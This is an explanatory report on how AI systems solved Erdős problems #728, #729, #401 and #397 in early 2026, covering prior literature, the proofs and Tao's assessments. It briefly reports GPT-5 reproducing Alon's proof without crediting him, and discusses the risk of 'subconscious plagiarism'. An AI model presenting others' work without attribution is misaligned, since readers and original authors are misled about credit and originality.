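The note is strong evidence that the method was available in 2015, but weaker evidence that someone would have solved #728 without the AI. Pomerance wrote it knowing that a solution existed and roughly how it went, and he thanks Alexeev, Sothanaphan and Tao for comments and for pointing out errors. The lemma on k! first appeared publicly in the AI proof. He may well have thought of it independently, as a specialist could, but the record does not show what he would have written if nobody had sent him the problem.

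### How Tao revised his account

On 5 March 2026 Tao edited the Mastodon thread where he had discussed the solution. He wrote that its methods were "very similar" to those of Pomerance's earlier paper, which he dated to 2014, and that Pomerance's note showed how the earlier methods also solve #728. He still credited the AI with the first solution to address the problem explicitly.

He had already acknowledged in his announcement that similar results existed, so the edit did not reverse it. In January a reader could have taken "similar methods" to mean only that both proofs count carries, as most work on the central binomial coefficient does. By March it was clear that the two proofs agreed at nearly every step. This left his claim about the statement intact but ruled out any suggestion that the method was new.

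Tao's wiki also treats novelty as provisional. It lists AI solutions with no known predecessor in one section and moves them to another if someone finds an earlier solution. Sothanaphan similarly writes that nobody has found a prior solution to #728, but that one may exist.

### Problems with an older solution

Other AI solutions from the same winter show that a result can have one of these kinds of novelty without another. In #333, the problem that Barreto announced on Christmas morning, the statement was old and the earlier proof was similar. The same happened with #897, which is about additive functions, those with f(ab) = f(a) + f(b) whenever a and b have no common factor. Erdős asked whether, if such a function exceeds any fixed multiple of the logarithm at some prime powers, the jump from f(n) to f(n + 1) must also exceed any fixed multiple of log n for some n. The answer is no. Google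 DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 897* credits the counterexample to a construction that Wirsing published in 1981 and describes the AI system Archivara as having "rediscovered" it. Aristotle formalised the result in Lean, and the Lean proof is correct even though it came 44 years after Wirsing's construction.

#1026, on monotone subsequences with large sums, came out differently. Here too an older result turned up, but the AI had reached the answer by a different route. The statement was old and the proof was new.

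The most instructive comparison is #281, which Erdős and Graham posed in 1980. Take an infinite list of whole numbers n₁, n₂, … and choose a remainder for each. Cross out every integer that leaves the chosen remainder on division by n₁, then do the same for n₂, and so on. Suppose the integers that are never crossed out have density 0 for every choice of remainders. The problem asks whether, for any target density, such as 1%, there is a fixed number of steps that brings the density of the remaining integers below the target for every choice of remainders.

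In January 2026 Neel Somani gave the problem to GPT-5.2 Pro, which used ergodic theory, the study of the long-run behaviour of dynamical systems, to prove that the answer is yes. Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem while a new database reveals most*. This implies that he considered the earlier cases, including #728, less clear.

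KoishiChan then found a much shorter solution that combines two older theorems. Rogers proved that, after any fixed number of steps, the density of the remaining integers is greatest when all the chosen remainders are 0. With the numbers 2 and 4, for instance, remainders 0 and 0 leave half of all integers, because the multiples of 4 are already gone, while remainders 0 and 1 leave only a quarter. So it is enough to consider remainders of 0. For that case, Davenport and Erdős had proved in 1936 that the density after k steps tends to 0 whenever the integers left at the end have density 0.

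Erdős co-authored one of the two theorems, yet he still posed the problem 44 years later. He probably did not know the other, Rogers's theorem, or had forgotten it. According to Tao, Rogers never published it, and it appears in print only in a 1966 textbook, where a footnote describes it as a private communication. Five experts, including Ford, Konyagin and Pomerance, learned of it only after writing a paper to which it was relevant. A keyword search is unlikely to find such a result, and even experts may not know or remember it.

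Tao moved #281 to the wiki's section for problems with earlier solutions, but noted that the AI's proof was still "rather different" from the one in the literature. Two published theorems imply the answer to #281 with hardly any further work. #728 is almost the reverse, because the AI's proof closely follows a published argument, but no published theorem is known to imply the full answer. Calling both solutions "new" or both "already known" would hide this difference.

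Neither of these is a clear case of a new method. A better example is #1196, which GPT-5.4 Pro solved for Price later in 2026. Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on that problem had begun with the same standard moves. The model instead used a formula that was well known in related areas but nobody had thought to apply to this type of question. By contrast, Pomerance had already applied the technique used in the #728 solution to the same binomial coefficient.

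### Whether the model reproduced training data

Many readers of such announcements suspect that the model has seen the answer before. This is reasonable, because GPT-5 had reproduced Alon's proof without mentioning him. For #728, the suspicion can mean two things, and the evidence has different implications for each.

There is some evidence against the possibility that GPT-5.2 Pro reproduced an existing proof of #728. The searches found no such proof, and the failed first attempt also counts slightly against it. A model that had memorised a complete solution would probably have produced it on 4 January, rather than giving a partial result then and the full theorem only after Barreto asked. It seems likely that the first proof covered only small constants, which is about as far as the published results go. The failed attempt is only indirect evidence, because models do not always reproduce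 what they have memorised and the first prompt may have pointed to an easier version.

The model is much more likely to have learned from Pomerance's 2015 paper, which appeared in a widely read journal and is also on his university web page. OpenAI has not published a list of the texts that GPT-5.2 learned from, so outsiders cannot check. The model may also have looked the paper up while working, since Sothanaphan's history does not rule out web access.

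The match between the two proofs does not settle whether the AI proof was copied from Pomerance's, because two mathematicians could easily arrive at the same outline independently. Kummer's theorem is the standard tool for the prime factors of binomial coefficients, and once someone applies it to C(2m, m), counting large digits is the obvious next step. The details are slight evidence against copying, since the AI proof uses the Chernoff bound and its own thresholds where Pomerance counts strings directly. But these details come from the simplified Lean proof. Aristotle ran twice between GPT-5.2 Pro's prose and that file, so the original argument may have been closer to Pomerance's or further from it.

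Even if the model had read Pomerance's 2015 paper, it could not have copied the solution from it, because the paper contains neither the lemma on k! nor the theorem. The systems had to recognise that the method applied, replace the product with a binomial coefficient and supply the missing lemma. A specialist who did this working from Pomerance's paper would have a publishable remark and would cite him. The AI systems did not cite the paper, and people on the forum added the citation.

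## Problems #729, #401 and #397

The carry argument behind #728 also settles Erdős problems #729 and #401. Barreto and Leeham used AI to solve #729 on 10 January 2026, four days after the full proof of #728, and an AI solution to #401 followed on 11 January. That same weekend, software engineer Neel Somani solved #397 with GPT-5.2 Pro. This problem is also about central binomial coefficients, but its solution is a short identity that does not use carries.

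### Ignoring the small primes

Erdős proved that a!b! can divide n! only if the gap a + b − n is at most a fixed multiple of log n, and his proof uses only powers of 2. Problem #729 is about what happens when 2 and other small primes are ignored. Given a constant C > 0, are there infinitely many a, b and n with a + b > n + C log n such that the denominator of n!/(a!b!), in lowest terms, has only small prime factors? Here "small" means below a limit that may depend on C but not on n.

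The values n = 2000, a = 1010 and b = 1000 are a solution of #728 with a gap of 10. In lowest terms, 2000!/(1010!·1000!) has denominator 3240 = 2³·3⁴·5, so every prime from 7 upwards cancels.

The trivial solutions that satisfied the original wording of #728 do not work for #729. For example, if a = b = n, the fraction is 1/n!, whose denominator is divisible by every prime up to n. So #729 did not need the kind of correction that the forum had to make to #728.

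The answer to #729 is yes, for every C. Bloom's page, *Problem #729*, is easy to misread because it also paraphrases the question the other way round, as whether Erdős's bound still holds if one ignores small primes, and the answer to that version is no.

Problem #401 is a more precise form of the same question. It allows only the first r primes in the denominator and limits how often each may occur. Formally, a!b! must divide

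n!·2ⁿ·3ⁿ·5ⁿ·…·p_rⁿ,

where p_r is the r-th prime. The question is whether, for infinitely many n, the gap can exceed f(r) log n, for some function f that grows without limit as r does. In the example with n = 2000, the first three primes are enough, and their exponents of 3, 4 and 1 are far below the permitted 2000. A positive answer to #401 implies one to #729, because for any C one can choose r large enough that f(r) is at least C.

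### One theorem and three corollaries

The proof of #728 shows that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), which means that C(2m, m) has at least as many factors of every prime p as C(m + k, k). When m is large, it usually has many more. Sothanaphan bases a general theorem on this excess, and the solutions to all three problems follow from it.

Call the difference ν_p(C(2m, m)) − ν_p(C(m + k, k)) the surplus at p. According to the theorem, there are positive constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for almost all m, every k up to exp(c₁√(log m)) satisfies

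- surplus at p ≥ c₂ log m/log p for every prime p ≤ 2k, and
- surplus at p ≥ 0 for every prime p > 2k.

Since m has about log m/log p digits in base p, the surplus at each prime p up to 2k is at least a fixed fraction of that number. The proof is the same as for #728, except with a larger allowance for spikes because k can be larger.

For #728, k is c log m, rounded down. The surplus is never negative, so C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), as required.

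For **#729**, use the same triples, with n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k. Then

n!/(a!b!) = C(2m, m) / (C(m + k, k)·k!),

so the exponent of p in this fraction is the surplus at p minus ν_p(k!). The prime p appears in the denominator only if this number is negative. That cannot happen for primes above k, which do not divide k!. For the others, ν_p(k!) is at most k/(p − 1), so it is enough that

c₂ log m/log p ≥ c log m/(p − 1).

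The log m factor cancels, leaving (p − 1)/log p ≥ c/c₂. The left side grows without bound as p increases, so the inequality holds for all primes above a threshold that depends only on c. Choosing c slightly larger than C makes the gap exceed C log n.

The limit is quite low. In Sothanaphan's sharper version of the theorem, c₂ can be any number below 1/2, so the condition is essentially (p − 1)/log p > 2C. For C = 1, it holds from p = 5 onwards, so only 2 and 3 can remain in the denominator. For C = 3, the primes up to 17 can remain, and for C = 10, the primes up to 89 can.

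The only remaining step for **#401** is to check how often each small prime p divides the denominator. Because the surplus is never negative, p divides it at most ν_p(k!) times, which is less than k. This is within the n occurrences the problem allows, since k is only about c log m. Allowing more primes lets c be arbitrarily large, as the problem requires.

For any chosen c, almost every m gives a triple that works for all three problems.

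### Whether the later solutions started from the first

Bloom's page credits #729 to Barreto and Leeham (probably Price), who used ChatGPT and Aristotle. Feng and colleagues attribute the solution of #401 to GPT-5.2 Pro and give Barreto partial credit. Sothanaphan describes both solutions as autonomous.

It is less clear whether GPT-5.2 Pro had the proof of #728 to work from. Bloom's page describes the solution of #729 as "a modification of the argument used for" #728, which suggests that the work started from that proof. Sothanaphan writes that people noticed only afterwards that modifications of the #728 argument would solve both problems. Both accounts could be true, since the model could have rediscovered the carry argument from the statement of #729 alone, and readers could then have recognised it. Neither account describes the prompts. The proof had been public since 6 January, so a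 model with web access could have found it even if nobody supplied it.

If Barreto or Leeham did paste in the earlier proof, the mathematics in the prompt would still have come from a machine. They would have contributed the suggestion that this proof was a good place to start. That is a hint about the method, but it would not have required much insight, because the page for #729 also refers readers to #728 and #401.

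### Problem #397 and its identity

Write B(x) for the central binomial coefficient (2x)!/(x!)², so that B(1), B(2), B(3) and B(4) are 2, 6, 20 and 70. Erdős and Graham asked in 1980 whether the equation

B(m₁)·B(m₂)·… = B(n₁)·B(n₂)·…

has only finitely many solutions in which the numbers m₁, m₂, …, n₁, n₂, … are all distinct. Without the last condition, anyone could write the same product on both sides. Very short products do not work. Leo Moser had shown that B(x) is never equal to B(y)·B(z), a result that forms the background to Erdős (1964), *On Some Divisibility Properties of (2n choose n)*.

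Somani pasted the problem into ChatGPT, let it think for 15 minutes and came back to a full solution, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*. He said he wanted "to establish a baseline" for which open problems language models can solve and where they struggle. He read the proof himself, then had it formalised with Harmonic's software. eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* names the systems as GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle and reports that Tao accepted the proof.

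The answer is that there are infinitely many solutions. Bloom's page, *Problem #397*, gives the family. For every a ≥ 2, put c = 8a² + 8a + 1. Then

B(a)·B(2a + 2)·B(c) = B(a + 1)·B(2a)·B(c + 1).

For a = 2, c is 49 and the identity is B(2)·B(6)·B(49) = B(3)·B(4)·B(50). The last factors on each side have 29 and 30 digits, but there is no need to multiply them out. The smaller factors give 6·924 = 5544 on the left and 20·70 = 1400 on the right, and 5544/1400 = 3.96. So the identity holds if B(50)/B(49) is also 3.96. Consecutive central binomial coefficients satisfy

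B(x + 1)/B(x) = 2(2x + 1)/(x + 1) = 4 − 2/(x + 1),

and for x = 49 this is 4 − 2/50 = 3.96.

The same calculation proves the general case. Applying the ratio formula to the smaller factors gives

B(a)·B(2a + 2) / (B(a + 1)·B(2a)) = (4a + 1)(4a + 3)/(2a + 1)² = 4 − 1/(2a + 1)².

This must equal B(c + 1)/B(c), which is 4 − 2/(c + 1). The two are equal exactly when c + 1 = 2(2a + 1)², and expanding the square gives the formula for c. The identity also holds for a = 1, but then a + 1 and 2a are both 2, so the numbers are not distinct.

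Few readers will need Lean to check #397, since anyone who knows how to cancel factorials can do it in a few minutes. The proof of #728, by contrast, has many estimates where an error could go unnoticed.

### Earlier solutions to #397

Feng and colleagues had already obtained this solution from Aletheia, their research agent built on Gemini, in a run between 2 and 9 December 2025. Aletheia's family is the same, with k in place of a + 1. Feng and colleagues held back their results while they checked the literature, and Somani's solution was public by the time they published. They write that internal logs can confirm the date of the run but that they are content to cede priority.

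Neither AI system was first, however, because #397 is a variant of a problem from the 2012 selection test for China's team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as someone later noticed. *China Team Selection Test 2012*, by the forum users yunxiu and littletush, gives the wording. In the notation used here, contestants had to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of finite sets with no number in common such that the product of B(x) over the first set, divided by the product over the second, equals 2012.

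This differs from #397 only in asking for a quotient of 2012 instead of 1, and the difference is easy to bridge. Since B(1) = 2, B(5) = 252 and B(252)/B(251) = 503/126,

B(1)·B(5)·B(252)/B(251) = 2·252·503/126 = 2012.

That gives one pair of sets. Multiplying by any member of the family for #397 with a > 252 leaves the quotient unchanged and adds only new numbers, so there are infinitely many pairs. The contest problem therefore amounts to #397 plus one piece of arithmetic. Feng and colleagues call the two problems essentially identical, and noticed that one person on the contest forum had complained that the contest problem was "too easy".

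There is also an answer in a research journal. Yang, Togbé and Wu (2013), in *Diophantine equations involving normalized binomial mid-coefficients*, study products of the numbers B(x)/4ˣ and find infinitely many cases in which two such products are equal. In their families with three factors on each side, the powers of 4 do not cancel, so the products of the B(x) themselves differ by a factor of 4. But in one of their families with four factors, the numbers on each side have the same sum, and the powers of 4 disappear. Its first member is

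B(57)·B(68)·B(81)·B(101) = B(58)·B(67)·B(80)·B(102),

where the numbers on each side add up to 307. The ratio formula confirms it, because the quotient of the two sides reduces to (3/2)·(5/6)·(4/7)·(7/5) = 1. The family continues indefinitely with distinct numbers, so it settles #397. Yang and his co-authors do not cite the 1980 source of the problem, and the published discussions of Somani's solution do not cite them. This looks like another answer that a search for Erdős's wording would miss.

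Bloom's page of 14 January credits Somani and mentions neither the contest nor the 2013 paper. It mentions an earlier MathOverflow question, where the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies had given another construction. Bloom thought Elkies's construction could probably produce infinitely many solutions but had not confirmed it. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397*, the entry in its Lean collection, has much the same text. Feng and colleagues are stricter with their own result and class it as an "independent rediscovery", a correct solution that people later find in the literature. #397 also belongs among the problems with an earlier solution under the rule that Tao's wiki applied to #281.

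eWeek had reported, citing Tao, that the new solutions were original proofs, unlike the literature searches of October 2025. For #397, this is true only in the limited sense that the model seems to have derived the identity without looking it up. Problems from selection tests circulate widely online with solutions, so either model could have learned the trick in training. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had taken the solution directly from a source, but they point out that logs cannot rule out memory. They call the danger "subconscious plagiarism".

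Two models from rival companies produced exactly the same family, although others exist. This is weak evidence of copying, because comparing neighbouring central binomial coefficients and solving for c also gives that family.

### One idea or three

Sources differ on how many problems were solved that week. eWeek lists #728, #729 and #397. Feng and colleagues list eight Erdős problems that language models had solved fully autonomously by the end of January, including #401, #728 and #729. They leave out #397 because of the contest problem but include #281, although they acknowledge that its solution duplicates earlier work. Removing #281 and counting the three related problems as one argument reduces the total from eight to five.

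The questions in #728, #729 and #401 differ enough to justify separate entries on Bloom's site. A positive answer to #728 does not imply one to #729. The divisibility in #728 shows only that the surplus is not negative, whereas for #729 the surplus must also cover the factors of p in k!, for every prime p above the limit. Deriving #729 from the theorem of 6 January therefore requires going back to its proof and noticing how many carries it leaves unused.

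They share one mathematical idea. After proving that almost all m have many carries in every relevant base, #729 follows from comparing two fractions, and #401 needs one further line. A human author who found all this would normally publish one theorem with three corollaries, which is how Sothanaphan presents it.

Extending a proof also demonstrates less than finding a new one. To solve #728, the systems had to find a strategy without knowing whether it would work. With that proof available, solving #729 means recognising that a known strategy applies and working out what to change. Much of ordinary research consists of this useful skill, but it is easier and shows less about how the model would handle an unfamiliar problem. If GPT-5.2 Pro did not have the earlier proof, it found the carry argument more than once, which would make its success on #728 look less like luck. Even then, three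 successes with one technique would not show that the model can handle different kinds of problem.

In the paper by Feng and colleagues, Barreto stresses that the arguments for these problems closely follow earlier human ones, and the paper says that the solutions to #401, #728 and #729 appear to be inspired by Pomerance. Nature's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* similarly reports that the systems mostly reused techniques from the literature for some of the Erdős problems that Price and Barreto solved together.

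## The arXiv paper and the rewriting of the proof

Sothanaphan's paper first appeared on arXiv, a public archive of research papers, on 12 January 2026. By then the proof had been translated back and forth between prose and Lean. While revising the paper, Sothanaphan worked out the general theorem behind #728, #729 and #401.

### From GPT-5.2 Pro's argument to the paper

| Date | Text | Written by |
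|---|---|---|
| By 4 January | Prose argument for one version of the problem | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| 4 January | Lean proof of that version | Aristotle |
| 5 January | Prose argument for the clarified problem | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| 6 January | Lean proof of the clarified problem | Aristotle |
| 6 January | Simplified Lean proof | Aristotle, run by Alexeev |
| After 6 January | English drafts for the forum | ChatGPT and Sothanaphan |
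| From 12 January | Paper on arXiv, in several versions | Sothanaphan, with much of the text by ChatGPT |

Sothanaphan wrote the paper because people were calling the solution a milestone and would want to know how complex and how original the proof was. That was hard to judge from a Lean file. For example, the central step is called lemma_good_m_exists_any_c in Lean. In the paper, he describes the values of m that this step finds as "carry-rich but spike-free", the two properties they need.

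The paper also has plots of the main inequality for k = 10 and m from 1000 to 2000, at the primes 2 and 13. Sothanaphan averaged each curve over 25 neighbouring values to make it readable, so the plots show where the inequality tends to hold, but not whether it holds for a particular m. At m = 1017, for example, the inequality fails for the prime 13. In base 13, 1017 is 603, which doubles without a carry, yet the last number in the block from 1018 to 1027 is a multiple of 13.

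The revisions added a survey of related literature, a history of the proof, the general theorem and finally explicit bounds. An early version has eight references, and a later one adds Bloom's pages for #729 and #401 and Pomerance's note. One version is dated 15 January 2025, evidently a mistake for 2026.

The survey helps readers judge how hard the problem was. It traces the case of small constants to published solutions of Aufgabe 557, a problem Erdős set in *Elemente der Mathematik* in 1968. It also describes recent work on the opposite problem of finding numbers that cause very few carries in several bases at once. Croot, Mousavi and Schmidt found infinitely many such numbers for any fixed number of sufficiently large primes, and Bloom and Croot strengthened this line of work in 2025. Such numbers are rare, unlike the ones #728 needs, so #728 is the easier of the two problems. Readers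 could not learn this from the Lean proof alone.

The explicit bounds came from another conversation with ChatGPT. They depend on the sharper count, which includes all carries, not only those from large digits. Sothanaphan treats the carries as a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the one before. In base 3, for example, a random digit causes a carry with probability 1/3 if none arrives from the right and 2/3 if one does. In every prime base, half of all places carry in the long run, so he can use 1/2 in the estimates where the original proof had to allow for 1/3.

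ChatGPT drafted the added material, and Sothanaphan edited and checked it. Alexeev's Lean file covers only the main theorem, so the evidence for this material is weaker and rests mainly on Sothanaphan's checking. Pomerance's note also supports the two main consequences, because it reaches matching limits.

### How Sothanaphan worked with ChatGPT

Sothanaphan openly acknowledges that ChatGPT contributed a large share of the text. He links to three conversations with it, about the main writeup, the explicit bounds and whether those bounds are the best possible. The first contains many drafts, but none is the final paper, because he rewrote significant parts himself. ChatGPT's drafts gave too much detail in the proofs, and their commentary was missing or irrelevant. He chose not to seek journal publication, so no referee has checked the paper.

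Fluent prose makes such drafts harder to check. In a human draft, a clumsy passage often marks a step that the author found difficult, so a reader knows where to look for mistakes. ChatGPT can write a wrong step as fluently as a right one, so the checker has to read every line equally carefully. For example, the paper's confusion of "fewer than" with "at most" occurs in a smooth sentence.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, argues that polish also makes a proof harder to learn from. He uses the term "natural friction" for traces of an author's struggle, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph clearly rewritten several times. His example is a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He struggled through Bourgain's papers until he understood how their author thought, and he later sought those papers out.

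### The claim to be first

In the abstract, Sothanaphan calls #728 the first Erdős problem "regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system". He limits the claim to problems that Erdős posed and that Bloom's website lists. The word "regarded" refers to the forum's consensus, and "fully" excludes partial results like the one of 4 January. The abstract also names Barreto as the system's operator.

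That sentence omits the most important condition, that no earlier solution was known. In his history of the proof, Sothanaphan adds that nobody had found one "as of the date of this writing", and that it is impossible to rule one out. Without this condition, #728 would have had rivals such as #333, where Barreto's similar claim failed because of an earlier paper, not because a human had helped the model.

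Pomerance wrote his note after the AI proof, so Sothanaphan did not have to withdraw the claim. The claim also never depended on a new method, and the same abstract describes the overall strategy as similar to earlier work by Erdős and Pomerance.

### Tao's case for rapid rewriting

When Tao announced the milestone on Mastodon, he wrote that the ability to quickly write and rewrite explanations of a proof with AI was "more interesting than the solution itself".

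Mathematicians usually spend a long time producing even one readable manuscript. When a referee asks for changes, they tend to make local ones, such as repairing the proof of a single lemma, and often avoid reorganising the whole paper because it takes a lot of work and can easily introduce new errors. He argued that AI drafting reduces the work and proof assistants can catch the errors, so someone who did not write the original argument could produce a version for a particular audience, at the level of rigour that audience wants.

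He still wanted one official paper, held to the highest standard, with people writing most of its essential parts. AI text and Lean code could cover the routine proofs. Many looser versions, largely written by AI, could accompany this paper for readers with different needs.

The history of #728 supports part of this. Within about a week, people who had not found the argument turned an unwieldy Lean file into a simpler one and then into a paper. The paper fits his plan less well. It is the closest thing to an official account of the AI proof, but ChatGPT wrote much of it. Sothanaphan also put the sharper carry count in an appendix and left the main proof unchanged, much as an author would have done before AI.

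Lean does not check the English text of a proof, so rewriting a formally verified proof can introduce errors. To check each new version formally, someone would have to translate it back into Lean, and even that would not show whether its explanations were helpful or its references complete.

### Producing proofs and digesting them

The wiki that Tao started for AI contributions includes a related warning that AI solutions may lack the context a human author would supply. In his spring 2026 talk *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao explained why this had rarely been a problem before. People who spend months on a proof also learn how it relates to earlier work, where the difficulties are and what to ask next, and they usually write some of this down. An AI system can produce the proof without any of this context.

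His example was the solution of #1196 that Price obtained from ChatGPT. One of its key lemmas is Mertens's theorem, a standard nineteenth-century result about prime numbers. A human author would have cited it in half a sentence, but the AI text includes a proof and doesn't name the theorem, so the lemma looks central to the argument. Scientific American also quotes a judgement that the raw output was "quite poor" and that an expert had to sift through it to understand it.

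In the talk, Tao divided solving a problem into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. Digestion means finding the main ideas, connecting them to earlier work and understanding how someone might have thought of the proof. AI has made the first two stages much faster but has barely changed the third. He called a proof that has been generated and verified but not digested "two-thirds of a proof". The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* reported a rough consensus at the same symposium that understanding why a proof works remains a human task.

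By this measure, the Lean proof of 6 January was also two-thirds of a proof, and the rest followed unusually quickly. Sothanaphan explained the argument and found a more general theorem, other forum members connected it to the literature, and Pomerance derived the result from methods he had used for years. It helped that the proof was short, that a specialist had already done very similar work, and that many people were interested in a possible first.

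Later solutions were not assured of this much attention. Tao wrote on Mastodon that the wiki's list of claims awaiting assessment grew from one or two to nearly twenty after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and the solution of #1196 attracted publicity. At Stanford, he quoted as typical a comment from a user who had obtained a result after many attempts with GPT-5. The draft had passed several AI checks, but the user had no time to verify it and asked others to do so.

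Tao attributes this to an "incentive gap". The first person to post a proof gets most of the credit, so there is little reward for whoever checks it and explains it well. He had said in January that rewriting was becoming easy, but someone still has to want a better version and be able to recognise one. He thinks asking another AI system to improve the exposition "helps a little". Requiring a Lean proof with every submission would keep out wrong arguments, but readers would still have to make sense of the correct ones.

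An audience member asked whether mathematics had not always worked like this. The first proof of Endre Szemerédi's theorem on arithmetic progressions, for example, was complicated and opaque, and other mathematicians later found more illuminating ones. Tao agreed that the first person to prove a theorem is often not the best person to explain it. But he said the balance has changed, because if AI produces ten or a hundred results of that importance, there may not be enough people to find more illuminating proofs for them.

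By August, Tao had turned this concern into a rule for publication. Authors should have to show they can give a clear, expert-level talk on their result, with proper credit to earlier work. He considers a proof incomplete if no human can explain it, even when Lean has accepted it. The rule would be a serious obstacle for some people who submit to Bloom's website and say they are not qualified to check what they have posted. It would be a much smaller obstacle for #728, since Sothanaphan had worked through the whole argument and Pomerance is an expert on the subject.

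AI exposition is not always as poor as it was for #1196. In the second batch of First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems with unpublished solutions, experts graded answers from four AI systems on correctness and exposition. For seven of the ten problems, they judged at least one answer essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem, but the organisers still needed experts to read the answers.

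## In what sense the result was a milestone

Tao announced the milestone in one long sentence, with most of his qualifications in parentheses. The sentence is easy to misquote because it still reads smoothly without them but claims much more. He later added a note saying that people had quoted parts of the thread out of context, and pointed them to the caveats on his wiki.

### Tao's sentence, clause by clause

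Tao wrote that "the application of AI tools to Erdos problems passed a milestone". He was describing progress in an area of work only a few months old. He did not call the result a milestone for mathematics or say that the problem was important.

He said "more or less autonomously" and mentioned feedback, conceding that the AI had not gone from the question to the accepted theorem in one attempt. Barreto later gave another reason for caution when he told Quanta Magazine that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if he and Price told it that nobody knew the answer. They learned to make the problem sound easier than it was, which he called "gaslighting" the model. They discovered this early on, so they presumably did the same with #728. Such a prompt contains no mathematical idea, so the solution is still autonomous, but someone who had truthfully told the model that the problem was open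 might have got nothing useful from it.

The phrase "in the spirit of the problem" reflects the forum's role in deciding which version of the question counted. This qualification weakens the claim only slightly, since the final theorem answers every version. "To the best of our knowledge" is a larger qualification, since a single old paper could still overturn the claim, as happened with #333. Tao also acknowledged similar results obtained with similar methods, and he went further in his March edit.

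Tao called #728 evidence of a "genuine increase in capability" in recent months, but said it was also largely consistent with other cases in which AI had used existing methods on Erdős problems. In most of those cases, someone later found an earlier solution. Nobody found one for #728, which Tao attributed partly to the problem's faulty wording.

#728 was a first partly because no one had already published a solution. If someone had published the same argument in 1990, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle could have done the same work, and the result would have been a rediscovery. The date is useful for a history of the subject, but it is weak evidence of how much the systems had improved since December.

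### Four kinds of contribution

A few days later Tao sorted the AI-assisted solutions into four kinds, starting with those in which AI did the most:

- AI solves a problem entirely by itself, with a short proof that largely follows a standard technique. Often the literature contains a very similar result.
- AI modifies an existing solution, which may itself come from an AI, for example by turning a partial solution into a full one.
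- People and AI work together in a complex way, and the AI supplies crucial calculations or proves key steps. The results are new and moderately complicated.
- People write a difficult research paper by mostly traditional means and use AI for secondary tasks such as code, references or pictures.

#728 is a textbook case of the first kind, including the similar result in the literature. The step of 5 January also fits the second kind, because GPT-5.2 Pro upgraded its own partial solution. An example of the third is the later work on #1051, a problem that Google's Aletheia had solved. As Feng and colleagues describe, mathematicians then generalised the solution together with Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think, and the result became a research paper.

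Tao observed that, across the four kinds, the more the AI had done, the less difficult or novel the solution tended to be. One explanation is that AI could not solve harder problems alone, but according to The Decoder, Tao thought that how people chose problems was also partly responsible. Autonomous runs take little human effort, so people can try them on hundreds of obscure problems, many of which have simple solutions. A mathematician who plans to spend weeks working with an AI will choose a problem that deserves the time. The same pattern could therefore appear even if AI were as good at hard problems alone as with human help.

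### One success and the success rate

The solution of #728 showed that AI systems can settle an open question without relying on a human idea or a published solution, but it is much harder to infer from one success how often they can do so.

Bloom's website listed about 700 open problems that winter. Suppose an AI system has a one in a thousand chance of solving each of them. If people try it on the whole list, there is about an even chance that it solves at least one. If the chance per problem is one in a hundred, at least one success is almost certain. The first success would make the same headline in both cases, although the second system is ten times as likely to solve any given problem.

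Other successes soon made it less likely that #728 was a fluke. By early February, Feng and colleagues had also credited GPT-5.2 Pro with a solution to #205 that resembled a heuristic argument van Doorn had posted on the forum. But calculating a success rate would also require counting the failures.

In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao criticised this kind of evidence in general. Adamczewski and Bloom list four weaknesses he identified: people announce successes but not failures, often leave out the cost, and do not publish the prompts, and it is unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. All four are relevant to #728. Barreto and Price worked through batches of problems, but the published accounts focus on the ones they believed they had solved.

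### What happened when people counted the failures

Four projects give some idea of the success rate. They differ in how they chose the problems and in what they counted as a solution.

| Project | What the AI attempted | What it solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ivanisvili and Seven's database, from early 2026 | Open problems, mostly with GPT-5.2 Pro | About 1 to 2% |
| Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 Erdős problems listed as open | 13 (1.9%), including 4 with apparently new results (0.6%) |
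| AlphaProof Nexus, May 2026 | 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems | 9 (2.5%) |
| FrontierMath Erdős, from August 2026 | 68 conjectures chosen for interest and difficulty | 2 (3%) for GPT-6 Astra, none for four other models |

The closest thing to a success rate for GPT-5.2 Pro comes from the database where the mathematician Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven record both successful and failed attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* gives the rate as 1 to 2% and adds that the successes were mostly on easier problems. The rate is approximate because some attempts have not been reviewed. On the database's website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, "solved" means only that the model claimed a solution. Reviewers then label attempts with terms such as "incorrect", "partial", "known" or "technicality", the last for an answer that meets the wording but misses the intended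 problem. The forum would have labelled the first proof of #728 "partial".

Feng and colleagues checked answers more systematically. An AI filter reduced Aletheia's 700 answers to 212 that might be correct. Mathematicians gave a definite verdict on 200 of those, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős intended; the other 50 relied on an unintended interpretation, which often made the problem trivial.

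Nine of the 13 turned out to have earlier solutions. As many as nine had once seemed new, but the number fell to four as the team and outside experts searched the literature. The rate of new results was therefore 4 in 700, according to the figures of 5 February. Two of the four results solve only part of a problem, and the team's experts judged that none of the four was enough for a research paper by itself.

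Aletheia's run probably included #728, since Bloom's website still listed it as open in December, but the problem is not among the 13. Aletheia may have failed to solve it, or it may have found one of the trivial solutions, which would have put #728 among the 50. Either way, the feedback that Barreto passed on in January may have made an important difference.

AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, writes its proofs in Lean. A language model proposes a proof, Lean reports the errors, and the model tries again, for up to 3,000 rounds per problem. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) report trying the system on all 353 Erdős statements then available in Google DeepMind's Lean collection. It succeeded on nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

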